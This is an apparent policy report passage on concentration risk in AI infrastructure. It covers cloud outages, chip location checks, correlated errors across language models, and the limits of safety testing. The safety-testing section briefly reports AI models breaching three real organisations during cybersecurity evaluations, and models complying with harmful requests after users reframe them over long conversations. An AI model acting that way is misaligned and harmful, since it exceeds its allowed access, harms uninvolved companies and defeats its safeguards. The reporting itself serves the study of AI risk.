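| DynamoDB (database) | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | New connections failed |
| EC2 (rented servers) | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | New servers did not start or had no connection |
| Network Load Balancer (spreads traffic over servers) | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some connections failed |
| Connect (call centres) | 11:56 p.m. to 1:20 p.m., with a partial recovery | Callers heard busy tones or silence |
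| Redshift (data analysis) | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | Some databases could not answer queries |

Rented servers that were already running kept working, because the software that allocates chips can fail without stopping the chips already in use. An AI company that kept 500 GPUs running all night would still have had them in the morning, but one that rents more each morning as its users wake up could not have rented them.

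The fault also affected customers who had avoided Virginia. For an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. Afterwards AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide pending a fix. Other regions had evidently been running the same program, so the same collision could have happened there.

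### Dependence that nobody chose

heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage also stopped the messenger Signal for hours. Signal's users had not chosen AWS, and most had probably never wondered where the service ran. Companies, too, often depend on a cloud provider they did not choose. A bank may buy fraud checks from a software firm that rents its servers from AWS, or whose address-data supplier does. If a bank has ten software suppliers and each independently has a 30% chance of needing a particular cloud region, the chance that at least one needs it is 97%.

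A year to the day after the AWS outage, a "power event" stopped part of Google Cloud in London for about eight hours. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash, and some customers of Lloyds and HSBC could not log in. The failure also disrupted the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Seers and Howcroft (2026) report in *Europe’s financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks* that millions of bank customers lost important services.

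Yet the fault was in only one of Google's three London zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail separately. A firm with a working copy of its service in another zone should have been able to switch to it. Many of the affected firms either had no such copy or relied on a supplier that had none.

A second supplier may not help either. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked after the outage how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time. Both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year if their failures are independent, but for about 44 hours a year if half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud they share. The bank's contracts may look identical in both cases.

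Even separate zones can fail together in a war. In March 2026, during Iran's strikes on the Gulf states, AWS reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in the Emirati region were badly impaired, and AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere. A website can move abroad, but this is harder for a bank whose regulator wants its data kept in the country. Moving is harder still if the work needs frontier chips and only a few approved parties have them nearby.

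### One update on many machines

Machines that are thousands of kilometres apart and have different owners can still fail together if they depend on the same software. CrowdStrike, a security company, makes a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that made the program try to read a 21st value where only 20 existed. Windows machines that received the update crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted.

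CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Their failure did so much damage because they belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which tend to buy good security software. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. AWS could repair its record centrally, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time.

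If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages. Staged release leaves most machines without the new protection for longer, which matters if the update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about.

AI services have had similar failures. In June 2025 a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network, and ChatGPT gave errors for much of the day. OpenAI had too few connected chips to serve its users, even though the chips had not broken.

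Security flaws in the software for a widely used chip also affect many owners at once. In 2024 and 2025 the security firm Wiz found flaws in a tool that lets isolated programs use Nvidia chips. A malicious customer could have broken out of its own part of a server and reached other customers' data. Wiz estimated that more than a third of cloud environments contained the affected software. Nvidia issued fixes, but each system stayed vulnerable until its operator installed them.

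### Chips that calculate wrongly

A chip can also give a wrong result without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The cause is usually a defect in a single chip, such as a circuit that fails only at certain temperatures. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, six of which it attributed to silent corruption. That is one every nine days, counting only the cases Meta noticed.

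Such defects inconvenience whoever is using the chip, but they do not make thousands of hospitals fail together. A design fault could, because every chip of that model has it. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. The fault was in all the early chips, and Intel set aside $475 million to replace them. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for the chip, can also make many systems fail together, but it is much cheaper to correct.

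Google's and Amazon's own chips limit how far such a fault can spread. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in AI compute mainly to its TPUs. A flaw in Nvidia's drivers or chip design would not affect those. If Nvidia's chips supplied 60% of the world's compute and all of them had to stop for a day, the other 40% would keep running.

But customers could use that 40% only if their software already ran on it. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, is in a better position than most. In August 2025 a configuration error on its servers with Google chips (TPUs) made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers for about a week. The service stayed available throughout, and the error did not affect Claude on the other chips. But three kinds of chip need three sets of software, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

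Leaving Nvidia can also increase a customer's dependence on one company. Every large cloud provider rents out Nvidia chips, but customers mostly get TPUs from Google and Trainium chips from Amazon. A hospital supplier that moves from Nvidia chips at a small operator to TPUs at Google is no longer exposed to faults in Nvidia's chips, but it then depends on Google for both chip design and hosting. The move still helps the sector as a whole, as long as not every customer makes it.

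### Chips that report where they are

Export controls give governments a reason to want another piece of shared software on every frontier chip, because officials often cannot tell whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require covered chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Under a text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose this requirement.

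The bill is popular in Congress but had not become law by the summer of 2026. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March. In mid-July the managers of the Senate's annual defence bill planned to include it, but much about the defence bill was still unsettled, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office.

The location check could work by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the server is in Singapore, the round trip takes at least 3 milliseconds to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, and at least 26 to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, unless someone has extracted its key and used another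 computer near the server to answer in its place. A late reply proves little, because the network may be busy.

With regular location checks, officials could notice within hours or days that a container of servers had left Malaysia. The checks would not reveal a Chinese front company renting chips in a legitimate data centre, because those chips would still be in their approved location.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed on-site audits, or regular certificates from a company headquartered in the US that keeps secure control of the chips. Microsoft could presumably certify its own data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian operator would need inspectors or the timing system. So the draft would have given American owners an advantage on top of their exemption from licensing.

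Nvidia objects to building outside control into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a back door or "kill switch" would give hackers and hostile states a single weak point to attack. He compared the idea with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government was to have access to the keys, and researchers found flaws in the design. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry. A few days before Reber made his argument, Chinese officials had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

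Supporters of the Act reply that checking a chip's location is different from controlling the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund maintains that timing checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It also argues that the checks would let officials approve more exports, because officials who cannot detect smuggling have to restrict honest buyers too. If this is right, location checks could reduce concentration by making it safer to sell to a Malaysian or Brazilian operator. Nvidia weakened its own case somewhat in December 2025, when it said it had developed optional software that can show customers where their chips are. But customers can remove optional software if it is faulty, and a legal requirement might forbid them from doing so.

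The objection is much stronger against chips that outsiders can stop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses chips that would need a new digital licence at intervals to keep working fully. Suppose that licences last 30 days, expire evenly over the month and can be renewed only on the last day. If the licensing server fails for three days, a tenth of the world's frontier chips stop. If licences last one day, the same outage stops all of them. Letting chips renew ten days early would prevent the stoppage and most of the panic, at least with 30-day licences. But a smuggled chip could then work for up to a month before it stopped, or longer if licences lasted longer.

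No grace period would protect against a faulty or malicious command to cancel every licence. Today an attacker who wants to stop the chips of Google, Microsoft and a hundred smaller owners has to break into many different systems. With a universal licence, stealing one signing key might be enough. The key could be divided so that several people in different places had to approve a cancellation, and the chips could wait before acting on it. These safeguards would make an attack harder, but they would also slow a government that wanted to stop a dangerous system.

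### Do large operators fail less often?

Large operators have advantages over small ones. AWS engineers found the source of the 2025 outage within 50 minutes in the middle of the night, when a small company may have nobody awake who understands the system. Large operators may also learn of security flaws earlier. The biggest cloud providers had months to prepare before the Spectre and Meltdown flaws became public in January 2018, while several smaller ones learned of them only when the public did.

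Firms' own systems also fail often. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the law on technology risk in finance, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The other two thirds had other causes, so a bank that moves its servers to Google may have fewer failures. But these proportions don't show how many banks each failure affected, which is what matters for systemic risk.

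As in the example of the hospitals, harm may grow faster than the number of customers affected, and a large operator then has to be much more reliable than a small one to do less harm overall. Let *k* small operators of equal size each fail *p* times a year, rarely at the same time, and suppose one large operator replaces them and fails *q* times a year. If the harm from a failure grows with the number of customers to the power *g*, the large operator does less harm when

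*q* < *p* / *k*^(*g* − 1).

| If four times as many customers means | Replacing 20 small operators, the large one must fail | Replacing 100 small operators |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the harm (*g* = 1) | less often than one of them | less often than one of them |
| 8 times the harm (*g* = 1.5) | 4.5 times less often | 10 times less often |
| 16 times the harm (*g* = 2) | 20 times less often | 100 times less often |

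For a shop's website, the first row is probably about right, because customers can go to another shop if one is closed and lose little by waiting until tomorrow. For card payments or emergency care, the lower rows are more realistic, because the alternatives people would turn to are down at the same time. An operator might well be five times as reliable as a small competitor, but a hundred times would be extraordinary.

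The table also assumes that the outages last equally long, so an operator that recovers twice as fast can be allowed more of them. To apply the table, researchers would need a record of every serious failure at large and small operators, including how long it lasted, how many customers it affected, what share of them had a backup that worked, and some measure of the harm. They would also need to count failures per customer served, since a company with a thousand data centres will naturally have more failures than a company with one.

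Public records of failures are far from complete. AWS publishes a summary when a failure has a broad and significant effect on customers, and keeps it online for at least five years. Many small operators publish nothing. Very large failures are also too rare to compare quickly. If each of five hyperscalers has one every ten years on average, five years of complete records would contain two or three.

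European regulators could get further than anyone else. Under DORA, financial firms report serious incidents and keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities collected these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. Officials could combine the incident reports with the registers to see how many firms used the supplier behind each incident and how many of those firms failed. They could then estimate *g* for payments or insurance from actual outages, at least roughly.

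Faster repairs can sometimes increase the risk of failure. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested in December 2026 that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, because AI speeds up the discovery of flaws (Reuters, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). Large operators could meet such deadlines more easily than small ones. But a deadline of a few hours would leave little time to test a patch on a small group of machines first, making another failure like CrowdStrike's more likely.

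### Rules for critical suppliers

Britain and the EU now directly supervise some companies that supply technology to financial firms. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system's stability. It designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

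Tech Monitor reports that these nine companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them, but only for specific services that the financial system depends on. Google had been under this oversight for three months when its London zone lost power. That is too short a time to judge the rules, but the regulators had the authority to demand an explanation.

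The EU's November 2025 list names 19 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, telecoms firms and data-centre operators. They face annual risk analyses and on-site inspections. About 30 supervisors, fewer than two per company, were to do this work from 2026, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The Virginia outage involved an interaction between half a dozen systems at AWS alone, so a team this small probably could not find such a fault in advance. It could more realistically check that a supplier has rehearsed its recovery. AWS had not rehearsed recovering from the expired leases in that outage.

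A supplier's own suppliers are harder for regulators to examine. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that regulators may examine them through the listed companies' subcontracting procedures. That would help with a company that Microsoft relies on, but not with a small fraud-checking firm that rents from an unlisted cloud.

Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably qualify, but he gave no date. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

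*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that DORA already requires banks to test AI systems that support a financial service. British firms must decide how much disruption an important service can tolerate, usually expressed as a length of time. A time limit works for a power failure but not for a model that responds promptly with wrong answers. Shelby therefore wants firms to set a limit for errors as well, and to check outputs against cases with known answers. The same checks could catch a chip or compiler that miscalculates.

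No company is on either list because of the chips it makes. Nvidia is absent, and Google and Amazon are listed for their cloud services. DORA's definition of a technology service includes firmware updates from a hardware maker, so the EU could in principle designate Nvidia if enough financial firms depended directly on its updates. But most banks rent their frontier chips, so their registers would show the cloud company rather than Nvidia.

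Supervision of suppliers also leaves each bank responsible for its own fallback. Shelby's example is a bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a staffed call centre in case the assistant fails. The longer the assistant works well, the more the call centre looks like a waste of money. If the bank cuts the staff, its plan still lists a fallback, but nobody is there to answer calls. If many banks that use the same provider have made the same cut, a failure at that provider will leave all their customers waiting at the same time.

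## Why systems built on different models can still fail together

A bank whose AI provider goes offline can switch to another provider, if it has prepared for that. Switching helps much less when the provider's model is running normally but giving wrong answers, because the other provider's model may give the same wrong answers.

A restriction on chips could make such shared errors more common. Fewer firms might be able to train frontier models, more systems might then depend on each model, and each model's flaws might then appear in more places.

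### From chips to shared models

A developer can rent its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million hours on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. At $3 an hour that is $21 million, which a promising start-up can raise. A hundred times as much training would cost about $2 billion, and few firms could pay that even if every government approved them. So near the frontier, money probably limits the number of developers more than licences do. The main exceptions are Chinese companies that have the money but face licence restrictions because of where they are headquartered.

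Open-weight models further weaken the connection between chips and suppliers. A firm with a few dozen chips can download such a model, adapt it and sell the result. Many of the more than 2,000 models on one Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of the same few originals, such as Meta's Llama, so the market is less diverse than it looks. A chip restriction therefore reduces the number of models trained from scratch but hardly reduces the number of firms that sell AI. The buyer of an adapted model may not know which original it came from.

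Even when many models are available, many customers may choose the same one. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 some 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor of hiring software, HireVue. A shortage of chips did little to cause this. If five models are equally popular, two systems picked at random run on the same model 20% of the time. If there are twenty models, but one serves half the market and the other nineteen divide the rest equally, the figure is 26%.

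### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Sharing a tool can do harm even if the tool never breaks down and is better than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple hiring market. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own interviewers or use a ranking from a vendor, who sells the same ranking to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

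Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally mediocre. A firm's interviewers rank the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, independently of the other firm's interviewers. The vendor's tool ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Other firm uses its interviewers | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
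| Firm uses its interviewers | 44% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the tool | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other firm does, so both use it. Each firm's chance of hiring her then falls from 44% to 42.5%, and the chance that either hires her falls from 88% to 85%. If the tool leads the first firm to overlook her, the second firm is looking at the same list and finds her only 57% of the time, compared with 70% if it had used its own interviewers.

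Kleinberg and Raghavan show that however accurate the interviewers are, some better tool has this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top applicant in a ranking must on average be better than the runner-up. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm judged less accurately. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. In another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. There are also cases with fifteen applicants in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by making an equally accurate one of its own.

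The losses in their computed examples are small. One is about 4%, and in a market with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much better tool also removes the problem. If the tool in the table above ranked the excellent applicant first 75% of the time and second 15%, one of the two firms would hire her in 90% of cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market. A few very good shared models might therefore serve firms well on average, but an average over firms doesn't show whether the models keep making mistakes about the same people.

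### When every system fails the same person

Bommasani and colleagues measure how often systems fail the same people with a ratio they call outcome homogenization. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. If three banks each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.1% of those borrowers. If all three actually reject 2%, the ratio is 20. If the banks all use one model, they reject the same 10% and the ratio is 100, although no bank is less accurate than before.

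To test the effect of sharing training data, researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as whether someone has a job or health insurance, using either the same people's records or separate samples of the same population. Models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often, though not in every test. Their error rates were almost identical to those of the other models, so an inspector who checked only accuracy would have missed this overlap.

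Sharing a base model had less predictable results. The researchers adapted CLIP, an image model, to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The adapted versions failed on the same pictures less than models trained from scratch on those photographs, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They guess that CLIP's much larger training data kept the adapted versions from picking up quirks of the small photo collection. Systems that added only a final layer to an unchanged CLIP shared more failures than systems that retrained all of it, and the same was true of RoBERTa, a language model. So a supplier that simply sends its customers' questions to a rented model probably shares more of that model's failures than one that retrains it, although CLIP and RoBERTa are tiny by today's standards.

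### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) test whether separately developed models differ enough to protect against shared failure. They use 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they count only the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most right answers.

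| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agree more, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture adds 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy matters more than company or architecture. The researchers estimate by regression that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A developer that catches up with the leader therefore tends to make more of the leader's mistakes.

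One of the more surprising pairs is a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers know of no public statement that the two are related. A bank that bought one as a backup for the other would, for practical purposes, have been relying on a single model.

Models from 2026 don't look more independent than earlier ones, at least on one narrow task. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models estimated how strongly various factors affect outcomes such as the progress of diabetes. The errors of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96 (1 means errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). For two Gemini models, the correlation was 0.99. Part of this correlation apparently came from a shared failure to distinguish a factor's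 overall association with the outcome from its effect when the other factors stay the same. Removing this confusion lowered the correlations on real data, but they remained on a randomised test. The comparison covers only 34 estimates.

When errors are highly correlated, adding more estimates barely improves accuracy. The average of *N* estimates whose errors correlate at *r* is as accurate as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models that made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models would be equivalent to more than 1.7. Asking a single model thirty times is equivalent to only 1.1.

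Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job seekers. Twenty models rated 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, since all the firms would interview the same quarter. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected.

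Using more varied models had drawbacks in the same simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, the firms did best at hiring well-qualified people if they used the newest model from each AI company, even though those models agree with one another more than a random selection does. Applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

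### Hard questions or shared flaws

These measurements all depend on how much agreement one should expect from independent models. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and one is so tempting that it attracts 70% of those who get the question wrong, while the others attract 15% each. If two people independently get the question wrong, they will give the same wrong answer 54% of the time. A researcher who assumes the wrong answers are equally tempting, and so expects 33%, will conclude that one person copied from the other.

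In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyse both leaderboards with a method from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct response depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study.) They also treat every answer option as a separate item to capture how plausible the wrong options are. Once they allow for difficulty, the excess agreement shrinks a great deal, and for some pairs of models it turns slightly negative.

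That would nearly settle the matter if anyone could measure difficulty separately, but the researchers have to estimate it from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the question just looks hard. The paper demonstrates this with OpenAI's models, which presumably share designs and training data but show almost no excess agreement when analysed alone. The excess appears as the researchers add models from other developers. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

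The models on Helm may be too similar for the method to separate hard questions from shared flaws. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and they fall into two groups that follow common origins rather than skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real monoculture exists there. Ali (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, he finds little pattern across 24 models beyond overall skill, apart from a preference for certain answer letters, and that result depends on one small model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that could help with the dispute. It uses all the models outside the pair under study to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, though this too would hide a flaw that every model shares.

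For someone who needs a backup, why models give the same wrong answer matters less than this dispute suggests. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four got the same 172 wrong. Independent models with equal error rates would have to be wrong almost half the time to produce that many shared errors. Whether the questions were hard or the models had the same gaps, a user who asked all four would have been misled by their agreement. Questions that every model gets wrong aren't necessarily hard for a specialist, since someone had to know the answers to write the answer key.

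If the models share flaws because they learned from the same data, new developers using different data could help, but they would not help if the questions are hard for any model.

### Whether people pick up the errors

Shared errors would do more damage if people adopted them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 already resolved questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average.

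That number is less alarming than it looks, because forecasters' errors can correlate even when their forecasts don't. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people independently pick probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's guess has a variance of 1/12, so their errors correlate at (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. A better sign of a common flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

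To test whether people copied the models, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, he detected no further influence. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Its second measurement of the human forecasts also begins in February 2023, about two months after the launch and before any of the three models existed. And Metaculus forecasters are much more accurate than these models, so they have little reason to copy them, unlike a busy loan officer with a chatbot at work.

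Spiro also compared human and model errors across five subject areas. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. He suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing, but five data points can't establish that. If he is right, a bank whose staff take over when its model fails will still make some of the same errors.

### What more developers would buy

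Suppose *n* developers each supply one model to an equal number of systems, and one system makes a mistake. A second system, picked at random, runs on the same model with probability 1/*n*, and in the simplest case it then makes the same mistake. If it runs on a different model, it makes the same mistake with some probability *c*. The second system's overall chance of making the same mistake is 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*c*.

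| Chance that a different model makes the same mistake (*c*) | Five developers | Twenty developers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 10% | 59% |
| 30% | 44% | 34% | 24% |
| 60% | 68% | 62% | 9% |

The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm applies only when both models are wrong. If the second model correctly answers half the questions the first gets wrong, *c* is 30%, and going from five developers to twenty reduces shared mistakes by about a quarter. A government that compared only the number of developers would expect a reduction three times as large. By the same arithmetic, a restriction that cuts twenty developers to five does less harm than that government would expect, because the twenty developers' models already shared many mistakes.

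The top row is more realistic for faults specific to one developer, such as a bad update or a sabotaged model. Additional developers help against these faults almost in proportion to their number, provided they haven't all adapted the same open-weight model.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) addresses the other kind of fault, working out when several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. Some errors come from random choices during training, and repeating the training with new random choices helps with these. Let *q* be the chance that one run gets a given case wrong, and let *ρ* be the chance that the prediction changes when only the training sample changes. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a 1 − √*ρ* share of all datasets, the chance that *k* runs all get the case wrong is at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ. With *q* at 5% and *ρ* at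 1%, three runs are all wrong at most 0.8% of the time on at least 90% of datasets.

Retraining cannot supply information that the data lack. Suppose a condition affects one patient in 10,000 and a dataset has 10,000 patients. The dataset has a 37% chance of containing no one with the condition, in which case five models trained on it may all miss it. If five developers each collect 10,000 patients of their own, the chance that none of them has a case is 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case this limit is unavoidable, and that the amount of independent data needed grows with the logarithm of 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the acceptable joint failure rate. Their theorems cover simple yes-or-no classification, not frontier models. But the large developers all train on much of the same public internet, so twenty of them could easily have the same gaps in their data as five.

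A government that wants its chips to produce more diverse models would therefore do better to ask what data a new developer will train on. It could reserve some subsidised compute for groups with data that the others lack, such as hospital records or archives in languages that are rare online. Licensing officials do not currently consider training data.

Changing how a model works on a problem can also reduce shared errors, and it doesn't require another developer. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned programming tasks into precise statements of what the program should do. When two statements in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When the two statements were in different formal languages, those figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

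Buyers can check for shared errors by running two models on past cases with known outcomes and counting the cases both get wrong. Suppose a bank's main model gets 5% of cases wrong, and the bank is choosing a second model. The first candidate also gets 5% wrong but repeats 60% of the main model's mistakes, so both models are wrong on 3% of cases. The second candidate gets 8% wrong but repeats only 20% of the main model's mistakes, so both are wrong on 1%. The first candidate is the better replacement during an outage because it is more accurate. But if the bank wants to check the main model's answers, with a person deciding whenever the models disagree, the second candidate is better because it shares fewer of the main model's mistakes.

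## What concentration does to safety testing

A safety test evaluates whether a model, or a system built on it, can or does cause serious harm. A bank runs one when it compares two models' mistakes before choosing a backup. Many firms don't run their own tests and rely on those that the developer or an outside organisation ran before the model's release, so all their products built on the same popular model rely on the same few results.

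### What each tester can see

Several organisations may test a frontier model before it reaches a hospital patient or a bank customer, and each relies on the others for things it can't check.

| Tester | What it can test | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model with and without safeguards, its training data, earlier versions | That contractors' test environments work as described, and how customers will use the model |
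| Government institute or outside evaluator | The model before release, and internal records if the developer agrees | That the developer has shown it everything relevant and will release the same version |
| Firm that builds on the model | The finished product, with its own tools and data | Everything inside the model, and that the model will stay the same |

Developers still do most safety testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An outside evaluator's access depends on its contract with the developer. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes how Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. On the lowest tier, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Evaluators on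 the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only evaluator on the top tier, has access comparable to an employee's. A claim that a model was tested by an outside organisation can therefore mean very different things.

The firm that builds a product on the model normally sees only the model's answers. Shelby points out that the version it connects to may change without notice. Yet only this firm can test the complete product, which may be unsafe even if the model tests well.

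Suppose a model misreads the dose in one of every 2,000 medical letters, and a hospital processes 4,000 letters a day. If a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 95% of the errors, a wrong dose reaches a patient about once every ten days. If the hospital lets the same model, with the same test results, send orders straight to a dispensing machine, a wrong dose reaches a patient about twice a day.

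Instructions and network connections can matter just as much. When Anthropic's models breached three organisations during security evaluations in 2026, they had been told they had no internet access, although they did. That setup turned an exercise into an attack on real companies. Testing a base model can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic ran those models without the safeguards its customers get, which would have blocked the behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

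Long conversations are another gap in safety testing. Business Standard reports that a November 2026 Anthropic research paper argues that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user reframes it several times. Single-prompt tests are even less like the real use of a bank's assistant that remembers weeks of conversation.

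### One test for a thousand products

Concentration helps testers most in finding rare faults. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small firm that tries its product 300 times has a 3% chance. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six in which its models had broken into real systems.

Suppose it costs $1 million to do 30,000 test runs and have people examine them. A thousand firms that build on the same model could share one such test for $1,000 each. If they used twenty different models, they would need twenty tests, at $20,000 per firm. Firms sharing one model could instead run it 300 times each, which would make 300,000 runs, and about thirty firms would see the fault. But each might take it for a one-off glitch unless somebody collected their reports.

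Repairs also take less work, because a developer that hosts its own model can correct it for every customer at once, whereas each firm that has downloaded an open-weight model has to install the correction itself. Anthropic says that testing by the American and British government institutes has "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has an incentive to praise governments that can restrict its models, but any such improvement reaches all its customers.

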